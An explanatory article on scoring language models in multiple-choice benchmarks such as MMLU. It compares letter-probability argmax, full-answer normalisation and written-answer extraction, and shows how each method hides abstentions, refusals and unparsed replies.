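# Scoring language models on multiple-choice tests by their most probable letter, and the missing option to abstain

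## What does a multiple-choice test of a language model consist of?

A multiple-choice test of a language model consists of a set of questions, each with a fixed list of options and one correct answer; a template that turns each question into text; the model; and a rule for deciding which option the model chose. Under written-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the chosen option. Under letter scoring, the model writes no reply, and a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and counts the most probable letter as its answer. Letter scoring therefore records an answer to every question, even when the model would have written that it did not know.

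### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the vocabulary runs to more than 100,000 entries. Given a stretch of text, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function known as softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

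$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token probability distribution. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris", some on words like "a" or "located", and a sliver on everything else.

To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again. A temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at 1.0 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

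The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so programs add their logarithms instead. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.1. Their natural log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.61, which sum to −2.30. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable string.

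A program can compute this number for text that the model never wrote. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The program appends the candidate text to the question, runs the model once on the combined text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens. Letter scoring and full-answer scoring both use this method, but full-answer scoring compares the complete answer texts rather than just the letters.

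### MMLU and its prompt

The standard example of such a test is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built to cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Five questions per subject serve as worked examples, 1,543 are for tuning, and the remaining 14,080 form the test itself. (Researchers now usually work with 14,042.)

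The form of the prompt, the text that the model receives, depends on the kind of model it was meant for. Developers first train a model only to predict text, and the product of that stage is a base model. It has no particular disposition to answer questions. Faced with one, it may continue with a second question, since exam papers are also text. Further training to follow requests and hold conversations turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Hendrycks and colleagues mainly tested, was a base model, so the prompt had to make a letter the natural continuation. Their solution was the few-shot prompt: a heading, up to five questions with their answers filled in, and then the question that counts. An invented example, with a single worked question, looks like this:

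```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet has the greatest mass?
A. Saturn
B. Neptune
C. Jupiter
D. Earth
Answer: C

Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The prompt ends where the answer letter should come, and a letter-scoring program reads the model's probabilities at that point. The prompt contains nothing about uncertainty, and every worked example ends with an answer letter. The examples raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from about 37.7% without them (the "zero-shot" setting) to 43.9%.

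Those percentages are accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, with no penalty for wrong answers. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over questions rather than subjects, so subjects with more questions count for more. Accuracy is usually compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. With n options the chance level is 1/n, which is 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro, its harder ten-option successor. In 2020 the three smaller GPT-3 models scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, close to the chance level.

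MMLU scores have since spread over most of the scale. DeepSeek lists 90.1% for the base version of its V4-Pro model, up from 87.8% for the base version of V3.2. Some small models still score close to the 25% expected from guessing. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the training of a small base model, reports 25.9%, the same score as the smallest GPT-3 model six years earlier. OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model trained on ten times as much text, scored one point higher.

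### Abstention, refusal and the unparsed reply

When a model writes its own answers, some replies will contain no usable letter. This happens for different reasons, which affect how the score should be interpreted.

A model might reply to the question about orbits that it is not sure which planet is right. This is abstention, which means declining to choose because of uncertainty. On a question about dangerous pathogens, a model might reply that it cannot help with the topic. This is refusal, which depends on the content of the question and does not show whether the model knows the answer. A model might also answer the orbits question with only "Mercury, since it is closest to the Sun". The answer is correct, but a program looking for a letter finds none, so the reply is unparsed because its format does not match the program's search pattern. Biderman and colleagues call pattern-based extraction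 "highly imperfect" because outsiders can hardly separate compliance with the format from correctness without the extraction code and the model's outputs.

All of these count the same toward accuracy. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a four-option test on traditional Chinese fortune-telling, counts invalid and empty answers as wrong. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, by default keeps such replies in the denominator and gives them zero points. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* lists standard reasons for a detected refusal, an empty reply and a reply that breaks the required format, but none for "I don't know". If the prompt asks for a last line of the form "ANSWER: X" and the model writes only that it does not know, the scorer that looks for this line records a format failure, as it does for a correct answer without a letter, such as "Mercury".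 Evaluators who want a separate label have to add it themselves.

Unparsed replies can be rare. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own outputs, reports a 0% rate of parsing failures and invalid answers across all its models and benchmarks. Publishing this rate is useful because it rules out formatting as an explanation for the differences in scores. The rate would be meaningless under letter scoring, because comparing four numbers always yields a letter.

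### Why researchers took to scoring probabilities

Biderman and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of testing language models to the fact that the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. Multiple choice avoids this difficulty by limiting the possible answers to a short list. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it for similar reasons, describing generated language as "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and preferring a test that is simple to grade.

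Comparing probabilities further reduces the computation a test needs. When each option is a single token, as a letter normally is, one run of the model over the prompt gives the probabilities of all four. A written answer needs another run for every token, and a model that reasons before answering may write a great many. The evaluations in *DeepSeek-V4* allow a window of 384,000 tokens at the highest reasoning setting. The saving matters most in large evaluations. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a study of how well models compress new text, uses letter scoring to test 80 base models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, a total of over 1.1 million answers.

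Another advantage is repeatability. *Regret Pre-training* (2026), which proposes a new training method, justifies its use of probabilities by saying that they add no variance from randomly sampling tokens. The argument is sound but weaker than it looks, because written answers at temperature zero also largely avoid this variance. The paper also describes the protocol as a measure of the model's "intrinsic knowledge grounding", but repeatability doesn't establish that, because a score can be the same every time and still depend on the layout of the prompt or on whether the program compares letters or full answers.

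The case for probability scoring is strongest for base models and small models. Such a model may be unable to write a coherent reply in the required form, yet still give the right option a higher probability than the others. Biderman and colleagues defend probability scoring because it can rank models whose scores on written answers would be noise. They also concede its main weakness, which is that a test of written answers is probably a better guide to performance in use, since people read what chatbots write.

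### Where each method is in use in 2026

Much of this testing uses an evaluation harness, software that runs many benchmarks on a model in a fixed way and computes the scores. The research group EleutherAI built a widely used one, the LM Evaluation Harness, in 2021. The *Prompt Formats* page of its current documentation lists four ready-made ways to put the same question to a model.

| Format | What the model receives | What the program scores |
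|---|---|---|
| mcqa | Question, lettered options, "Answer:" | Probabilities of the letters |
| cloze | Question and "Answer:", without the options | Probabilities of the full answer texts |
| generate | Question, lettered options, instruction to end with a set phrase and a letter | Letter extracted from the written reply |
| cot | Question and instruction to reason step by step, without the options | Final answer extracted from the written reply |

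The documentation recommends "mcqa", which is letter scoring, for standard benchmarks with lettered options, including MMLU. Users can switch to another format with one suffix on the command line. The same questions can therefore be scored in different ways, and the term "MMLU score" alone does not specify which method was used.

Letter scoring is still normal in research on pretraining, the stage that produces base models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build an openly documented search system, gives its base models five worked examples and takes the most likely letter on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), on training models from the outputs of other models, compares probabilities on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks without generating any text. Marin, an open model-building project, runs multiple-choice tests at intervals during training and uses a separate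 system for tests that require generated text, according to its *Evaluation Overview*. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes both comparing probabilities and scoring written answers as common for base models.

The method also serves as a quick check of a model's general ability. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), an experiment on how a model's own earlier answers steer its later ones, uses a sample of 500 MMLU questions for this purpose. The program reads only the logits of the four letters, even though the prompt casts the model as a helpful assistant, a role in which it would ordinarily write a reply.

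Written answers have largely replaced letter scoring for the finished models that companies offer to the public. *DeepSeek-V4* has its finished models generate text at temperature 1.0 for knowledge and reasoning tests, including MMLU-Pro, so in 2026 MMLU-Pro has letter-scored results for some models and written-answer results for others. *WorldBench* (2026), a test with images, prompts 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, for a brief explanation followed by a choice, and extracts the choice with fixed patterns. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* instructs Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and four other systems to write a single letter. This resembles letter scoring, but the model can write something else, and an invalid reply earns no point.

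Part of this shift occurs because many companies withhold their models' probabilities or limit access to them, which leaves outside testers with the written text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a three-option test of advanced mathematics, compares log-probabilities for models whose weights anyone can download, but uses written answers for closed models, whose probabilities are unavailable. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, the scoring method depends on whether Google's Gemma 4 models reason before answering. If they don't, a program compares the probabilities of the options; if they do, it takes the letter from the last line of the output.

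## How does the scoring program pick the model's answer, and why is it never blank?

Under letter scoring, the program ignores "I", "The" and every other token outside the question's list of letters, so it always picks the most probable of the listed letters. Full-answer scoring works the same way, but with whole answers instead of letters. Only written-answer scoring can produce a blank, and whoever writes the script must then decide how many points to give it.

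### Letter scoring, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the method in a single sentence of their MMLU paper. As a procedure it has four steps:

1. Run the model once on the prompt, up to the final "Answer:", and read off the next-token probabilities.
2. Keep the probabilities of the option letters and throw away the rest.
3. Divide each of the remaining numbers by their sum, so that they add up to one.
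4. Record the letter with the largest number as the model's answer.

Let $O$ be the set of option letters, here A, B, C and D. Step 3 turns the probability $P(k)$ of a letter $k$ into its restricted probability:

$$\tilde P(k) = \frac{P(k)}{\sum_{j \in O} P(j)}$$

Step 4 is an argmax, which means the option with the largest value (as opposed to the value itself):

$$\hat k = \arg\max_{k \in O} \tilde P(k)$$

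Dividing the four numbers by the same positive amount doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change which letter is picked. The LM Evaluation Harness skips this step and compares log-probabilities directly, as Biderman and colleagues explain, which gives the same answer. Researchers need the rescaled figure only when they want a number to report as the model's confidence.

Putting the softmax formula into the definition gives

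$$\tilde P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in O} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of letter $k$. The sum over the whole vocabulary has cancelled out. A program that reads only the four logits can therefore compute the restricted probabilities exactly, but it can't tell whether the letters held 99% of the model's probability or a hundredth of 1%.

Suppose an instruction-tuned model would reply "I don't know" to a four-option question, and its next-token probabilities look like this (the numbers are invented):

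| Next token | Probability | Restricted probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (opening "I don't know") | 0.60 | – |
| "The" | 0.20 | – |
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The four letters have a total probability of 0.20. B has 0.08 of that, so the program records B with a restricted probability of 0.40 (0.08 / 0.20). If the answer key also has B, the model gets a full point, the same as a model that put 0.99 on B. If the software had let the model write a reply at temperature zero, the reply would have started with "I". Researchers have also measured this mismatch between the recorded letter and the written reply in real models.

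The 0.40 is the chance of B given that the next token is one of the four letters, which happens only one time in five here, so it is not the model's overall chance of writing B. If each letter's probability were cut to a thousandth and the difference given to "I", the letters would total only 0.0002. Their restricted probabilities would not change, and the program would still pick B.

### Why an argmax cannot return a blank

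An argmax over a non-empty finite list always returns a member of the list. A program can start with A as the provisional winner, replace it with B if B has a larger value, and then do the same with C and D. The provisional winner is always an option from the list, so the final winner is too. Division by zero can't occur, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

When options tie exactly, the procedure just described keeps the first one, but a program can also divide the point among them. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a test built from school science questions, has a "Challenge" set of questions that two simple solvers failed. Those solvers should have scored zero on it, but in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), which introduced the test, they score 1.02% and 2.03% because they occasionally picked several tied answers and received partial credit.

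Letter scoring can produce a blank only if the evaluator adds a rule for it. The evaluator could record a blank whenever the letters together hold less than half of the probability, in which case the example, at 0.20, would be blank. A stricter rule requires the letter to be the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. One of the three MMLU implementations that the company Hugging Face compared in 2023 uses this rule, and the example would score zero under it. Much of the information needed for such rules is already available. Biderman and colleagues describe an exact-match check, which tests whether the model would have produced a given string if the software had picked the most probable token at each step. All four letters in the example fail this check, but the argmax does not depend on the result.

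The program compares the probabilities of tokens, regardless of what they mean. According to its documentation, the LM Evaluation Harness lets users replace the letters with numbers, or with labels such as I, II, III and IV. If the labels were Roman numerals, the program would count the 0.60 that the example model puts on "I" as a strong preference for the first option.

Even "the probability of A" is ambiguous, because most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have one token for a letter at the start of a line and another for the same letter after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, puts a space in front of every label in the list of options, so that the label and the answer are the same token. The harness moves any space at the end of the prompt to the front of the answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds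 that treating the space and the letter as one token instead of two raises accuracy by up to 11%, enough to reorder some models on a leaderboard, though nobody reading the prompt would notice the difference. The gain exceeded 11% even for the largest model tested, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text.

### Full-answer scoring and the length of answers

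In the usual form of full-answer scoring, which OpenAI's researchers introduced with GPT-3, the prompt leaves out the list of options:

```
Question: What causes day and night on Earth?
Answer:
```

Researchers call this the cloze format, after the fill-in-the-gap exercises that language teachers set. The program computes a log-probability for each option's text in turn. For an answer $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, following a question $q$, the raw score is

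$$S(a) = \ln P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

and the option with the highest score is the model's answer. This is another argmax over a fixed list. "I don't know" receives no score unless it happens to be one of the options, so a model that would have written it still ends up with an answer on record.

Raw scores tend to favour short answers, whatever their merits, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number that is at most one. Evaluators correct for this by normalising the score, and Gu and colleagues sort the methods into four variants. In the last, $u$ is the prompt "Answer:" with no question before it.

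| Variant | Score of answer $a$ |
|---|---|
| none | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ |
| token | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ divided by the number of tokens in $a$ |
| character | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ divided by the number of characters in $a$ |
| pmi | $\ln P(a \mid q) - \ln P(a \mid u)$ |

The abbreviation "pmi" stands for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises an answer's probability above what it would be without the question.

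With invented numbers for the question about day and night, the four variants give the following scores:

| | The Moon | The Earth's rotation | The tilt of the Earth's axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Characters | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Log-probability after bare "Answer:" | −6.0 | −13.0 | −14.0 |
| Score: none | **−4.0** | −5.0 | −6.3 |
| Score: token | −2.00 | −1.25 | **−0.90** |
| Score: character | −0.500 | −0.250 | **−0.225** |
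| Score: pmi | 2.0 | **8.0** | 7.7 |

The model and its probabilities are the same in every row. The raw score picks the Moon, the shortest answer, while dividing the score by the number of tokens or characters picks the axial tilt, the longest. Only pmi picks the rotation, the correct answer, though with other numbers it could just as well have been the method that picked a wrong one.

EleutherAI, in *Multiple Choice Normalization in LM Evaluation* (2021), objects to dividing by the number of tokens because tokenisers differ. Two models could give every string the same probability and still receive different scores because one cuts the answer into more pieces. The harness therefore reports the raw result as "acc" and a version divided by length in bytes (in plain English text, a byte is a character) as "acc_norm". The pmi variant needs an additional run of the model for each answer. OpenAI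 used it for three of GPT-3's benchmarks and, according to EleutherAI, gave no reason for choosing those three except that it improved performance.

Some researchers publish more than one accuracy figure instead of choosing between them. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which proposes a new model design, reports both raw and per-token accuracy on the easier part of ARC, on the grounds that no single figure should be treated as definitive when the options differ in length.

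Gu and colleagues instead fixed one variant for each benchmark, after trying all four on 15 models. They chose pmi for the Challenge part of ARC and two other tests, because the answer options there tend to contain unexpected wording, such as "Whirlpool bath" where a model would be more likely to write "Bathtub". For MMLU and four other tests, they chose division by characters. On MMLU, pmi was the best variant for slightly more of the models, but using characters lowered scores by only 0.4 percentage points on average and takes less computation. They used no normalisation for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Dividing by characters raised some models' BoolQ scores a little, but Gu and colleagues attribute this to "yes" happening to have one more letter than "no".

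Choosing a correction partly because it raises scores is questionable, since a high score is supposed to be a finding. The harm here looks small. Across the ten benchmarks, the prescribed variant scores an average of at most 1.1 points below the best variant for each model, and fixing the variant prevents developers from picking whichever one gives their model the highest score.

Another drawback of the cloze format, which normalisation does not fix, is that the options never appear together in the model's input. Take the question "Which of these planets is closest to the Sun?" with the options Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn. Without the list, the natural continuation is "Mercury", and the probabilities of the four actual options are weak evidence of whether the model could have compared them. Gu and colleagues point out that an option such as "none of the above" also makes no sense in this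 format. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argues that the format explains much of the apparent difficulty of ARC's Challenge set for modern models. Showing all the options at once shrinks the gap between the Challenge and Easy sets, and on OpenBookQA, another science test, it raises the results above human level.

Evaluators can also combine the two formats. Biderman and colleagues tested a hybrid in which the prompt lists the lettered options, as in MMLU, but the program compares the full answer texts. Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model, scored 58.6% on MMLU with letters and 48.3% with the hybrid. Falcon-7B, a weaker model of the same size, scored 25.4% with letters and 29.1% with the hybrid. So the two methods can give different scores even when both prompts list the options.

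### Why OLMES uses answer texts for weak models and letters for strong ones

The opposite movements of Mistral and Falcon fit a pattern. Letter scoring tests a skill as well as subject knowledge. To put its probability on "B", a model has to favour the right answer text and also produce the matching letter at the end of the prompt. A small base model may be unable to match text to letter, yet still assign "iron" a higher probability than "basalt" after a question about what the Earth's core is made of. The cloze format requires little more than continuing a text, which is all a base model has learnt to do.

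Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-1.7-7B, a base model from their own institute, as it learned to answer by letter during training. They scored it on MMLU questions both by letter and by answer text. Early on, its letter accuracy stayed at chance, while its answer-text accuracy already gave a usable signal. Letter accuracy began to climb after about 400 billion tokens of training text, and late in training it was clearly higher than answer-text accuracy.

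Their comparison of 15 finished base models, with one billion to 70 billion parameters, shows the same pattern. On ARC's Challenge set, the eight weakest models were close to chance with letters but above it with answer texts. The strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with texts, so the cloze format made its error rate almost five times as high. Anyone who tested with only one format would therefore either conclude that the weak models had learnt nothing or greatly underrate the strong ones.

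OLMES resolves this by running both methods on every model and reporting the higher score, so it doesn't need to set a boundary between weak and strong models. In the MMLU results that Gu and colleagues publish, OLMo-7B scores 40.5% using answer texts, and StableLM2-1.6B scores 40.4% using letters.

The rule inflates scores slightly, because the higher of two noisy measurements is, on average, a little too high. The problem is worst for models near the chance level, where both scores are mostly noise. A column of OLMES scores also mixes two tasks, only one of which includes comparing options. These drawbacks seem acceptable for following base models as they grow, since the alternative is a long row of scores around 25% that don't distinguish one small model from another.

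### Finding the answer in a written reply

With written-answer scoring, the model from the worked example can write "I don't know". At temperature zero it does so every time. At temperature 1.0 it opens with "I" in 60% of runs and with "B" in 8%, so the same question may produce a blank in one run and a letter in another.

A script then searches the reply for a choice, usually with regular expressions, which describe text patterns. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, let the model reason in writing, then search for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J and, if that fails, for "Answer:" followed by such a letter. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examines the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Its script first searches for explicit declarations like "Final Answer",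 then for looser phrasings like "choice is B". If it finds neither, it takes the last isolated letter from A to Z anywhere in the reply.

The last resort recovers answers from some replies in an unusual format, but it can also record an answer where the model gave none. "I don't know" contains the isolated letter "I", so the script, as described, would read it as a choice of option I. The reply would then be marked wrong, or occasionally right if the question has nine or more options. A reply that discusses A and then C but gives no final answer would count as C. The more ways the script has of finding a letter, the more written-answer scoring behaves like an argmax.

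The instructions in the prompt also affect how many replies the script can read. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), ran many models on MMLU with the same worked examples and had them write the letter, partly because Anthropic supplied no token probabilities for its Claude 3 models. Most models followed the format of the examples, but Claude 3 replied in complete sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction for it: "Answer with only a single letter." This fixed the format, but it also ruled out any expression of doubt.

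Hendrycks and colleagues had already used a method that gets an answer from written text without any pattern. Besides GPT-3, they tested UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to answer questions. UnifiedQA writes a short text, and the program picks the option that shares the most tokens with it. This is again an argmax, but over the amount of overlap. If UnifiedQA had written "I don't know", the program would have picked the option that shared the most tokens with those words, or used its tie-breaking convention if no option shared any. Some evaluators now give the reply to a second language model and ask which option was chosen. This handles unusual phrasing better but adds the second model's mistakes.

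### What an unparsed reply is worth

When the script finds no answer, evaluators most often mark the reply wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams for medical professions, does this for refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs, so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and can't improve its apparent accuracy by skipping the difficult ones. Some of the blanks were reasonable. When the researchers removed the images from questions that depended on them, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family sometimes returned a correctly formatted reply with an empty list of answers and a note in Japanese that the figure was missing. These replies scored zero even though the script could read them.

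A more lenient rule gives a blank the average score of a random guess. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested whether models can find the right answer from the options alone. The prompts left out the question, and the models sometimes gave invalid replies, such as "(E)" when there were only four options. Each such reply got 0.25 points. The justification is that the strange prompt probably caused the mistake, so a zero would penalise the model unfairly. An appendix repeats every experiment with invalid replies marked wrong, and the conclusions still hold. Reporting both versions is good practice because it lets readers check how much the scoring rule affects the results.

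Wang and colleagues chose a third approach for MMLU-Pro. If both of their patterns fail to find an answer, the script picks an option at random and scores it as if the model had chosen it. They say this keeps evaluations consistent by ensuring that every question has an answer. On average, a random pick earns the same as fractional credit, $1/n$ of a point with $n$ options. That is a tenth of a point for most MMLU-Pro questions and slightly more for the 17% with fewer than ten options, so a model that never produced a readable answer would still score a little over 10% on average. But each pick earns either a full point or nothing, so scoring the same replies twice can give different totals unless the evaluator fixes the random numbers in advance.

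The Humanity's Last Exam analysis treats unparsed replies, 8.2% of the total, as missing data because most were empty outputs, failed connections to a company's server or crashes, and had nothing to do with how hard the question was. It then drops every model with usable replies to fewer than 95% of the questions, which leaves 29 of the original 37. Treating unparsed replies as missing makes sense for studying the test itself. If it were used to rank models, it would encourage skipping questions, which *JMed48k* guards against, because skipped questions would not count toward a model's score.

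Applied to the worked example, in which the model writes "I don't know" and B has the highest probability among the letters, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Answer on record | Points if B is correct | Points if another option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | B | 1 | 0 |
| Written answer, blank marked wrong | none | 0 | 0 |
| Written answer, blank earns 1/4 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
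| Written answer, random option | A, B, C or D | 1 or 0 (0.25 on average) | 1 or 0 (0.25 on average) |
| Written answer, blank as missing data | none | question drops out | question drops out |

The table omits full-answer scoring because that method uses a different prompt and different probabilities, so the example doesn't determine which option it would pick. It would still pick one, and the model would earn either one point or zero.

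The way a program scores blanks can change a model's accuracy on a whole test by several percentage points. On 100 four-option questions, a model might give 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 replies of "I don't know". Its accuracy is 60% if the program counts those replies as wrong, 62.5% if it gives each a quarter of a point, and 66.7% (60 out of 90) if it leaves them out. If the program replaces each one with a random letter, accuracy averages 62.5% but could fall anywhere from 60% to 70%. Gaps this large could be mistaken for a difference between two models.

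Readers can convert between these figures only if the evaluator publishes the number of blanks, and preferably the reasons for them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. It gives zero points both for replies stating that an image or some data was missing and for cases where a technical error or content filter prevented a reply, but it labels the two separately and reports how often each occurred for every model and exam.

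## Does the chosen letter match what the model would have written?

Some chat models begin their replies with the option letter, and for them the most probable letter nearly always matches the written answer. Others begin with "Sure!", a repeated "Answer:" or a refusal, and for some of these the two differ on more than half of the questions. Letter scoring can give lower or higher accuracy than scoring the written replies would, depending on the model and the test.

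### Two answers to every question

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter with the written reply question by question. (They are a different group from the makers of MMLU-Pro.) They tested six instruction-tuned models: Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and three models from the French company Mistral, namely two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions by the Pew Research Center, from which they kept 414 about public issues. The procedure had four steps:

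1. Put each question to the model ten times, with the options in a different random order each time.
2. Record the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply.
3. Let the model write its reply at temperature zero, and have a trained classifier decide which option the reply chose.
4. Count a mismatch wherever the two answers differ, and average the rate over the ten orders.

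The result depends on how accurately the classifier identifies the answer in each reply. On opinion questions, searching for a capital letter followed by a full stop agreed with a human reader on only 55% of replies. A Mistral model that the researchers fine-tuned on about a thousand hand-labelled replies agreed with the human reader on 99%, so classification errors can explain very little of the mismatch on those questions. For MMLU, the researchers used a similar classifier from their follow-up work.

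The MMLU prompt contained no worked examples and told the model to "only give a single letter". The results were:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
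| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Letter scoring gave all six models a lower accuracy, by six to seven points for the two smaller Llama models and by less than one point for the Mistral family. The gaps in accuracy are much smaller than the mismatch rates because mismatches partly cancel out. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which only the written answer is correct, $b$ the share on which only the letter is correct, and $c$ the share on which the two differ and both are wrong. Then

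$$\text{mismatch rate} = a + b + c, \qquad \text{written accuracy} - \text{letter accuracy} = a - b$$

For Llama 2 7B, the two accuracies differ by 6.1 points ($a - b$), but the letter and the reply differ on 51.4% of questions ($a + b + c$). Similar accuracies therefore don't show that the methods agree. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the accuracies are 0.8 points apart, but the letter and the reply differ on roughly one question in seven.

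Opinion questions have no correct answer, so mismatches don't cancel out, and each one changes the opinion that the researcher attributes to the model. The mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell with model size, from 66.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Stricter instructions reduced the rate for five of the six models, but many mismatches remained even when the instructions said to start the answer with a single letter.

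Showing the model an example of the format usually produced a worse match between the chosen letter and the written answer than giving it the strictest instruction. The example ended in "Answer: C", and letter scoring chose C for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The model's written replies to the same prompt were spread much more evenly over the options. MMLU's usual prompt is less likely to push a model towards one letter because it has five worked examples with real questions, but the experiment shows that a prompt's wording can easily change the letter probabilities more than the written choice.

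Letter scoring is still common in this field. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares ways of simulating survey respondents, calls reading the first token's probabilities a popular method. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which studies how closely language models' values match those of Europeans, instead lets the models reply freely because of the criticism by Wang and colleagues. This makes refusals visible, but the analysis leaves out eight survey questions because not every model answered them.

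### Refusals that became answers

Refusal explains part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions (coincidentally also its mismatch rate on MMLU), while the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. Wang and colleagues had expected refusals on sensitive survey topics, but they also found them on MMLU. Llama 2 7B refused every question in "moral scenarios", one of MMLU's 57 subjects, which describes short situations and asks whether the characters did something clearly wrong.

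There are 895 of these questions, about 6.4% of the test, and the model's written accuracy on them is zero. Letter scoring records a letter for each one, and some match the answer key. Even random guesses would add about 1.6 points to the model's accuracy on all of MMLU. Letter scoring therefore overstates the model's written accuracy in this subject, although it understates it over the full test.

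Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose of the test. Zero accurately describes what a user would have got from Llama 2 7B, but it is a poor measure of whether the model has learned what most people consider wrong. The letter probabilities may contain some evidence about that.

The hidden replies contained hardly any admissions of ignorance. The follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), reports hand labels for 1,900 replies to MMLU questions with their ordinary options. They include 99 refusals, all from Llama 2 7B, and 20 replies from Mistral 7B claiming that no option was correct. None of the 1,900 replies amounted to "I don't know". The prompt asked for a single letter, which discourages such a reply, and all three models in the sample date from 2023 or early 2024. For these models, letter scoring mostly hid refusals, opening phrases and differences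 between the scored letter and the written answer, rather than abstention.

### When the reply does not start with a letter

*Look at the Text* reports the largest gap for Google's Gemma 7B, whose letter and written answer differed on 56.8% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by written answer. Gemma often began by repeating the word "Answer:", as in "Answer: C", so the program was reading the probabilities too early. Llama 2 likewise began with a token that was only a space. When the researchers read Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second instead, the letters became slightly more stable but remained less stable than the written answers, so the position of the letter is only part of the explanation.

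*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) measured how often the most probable token in the entire vocabulary was an option letter. On MMLU the share was 85.9% for Qwen 2 7B, 27.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B, 10.7% for Phi-4 14B and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. So on roughly nine questions out of ten, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable next token was not an option letter, but letter scoring still recorded one as its answer.

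Those letters were far from random. Letter scoring gives Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 63.1% on MMLU, while a rule that requires the correct letter to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary gives it 6.4%. The contrast is even greater on SciQ, a set of science questions, where a letter was the most probable token on only 2.4% of questions, yet letter scoring gave an accuracy of 97.1%. Evidently, a model can rank the correct letter above the others even when its most probable response starts with a phrase. The strict rule would mark almost all of those responses wrong, which is as misleading as ignoring the phrases.

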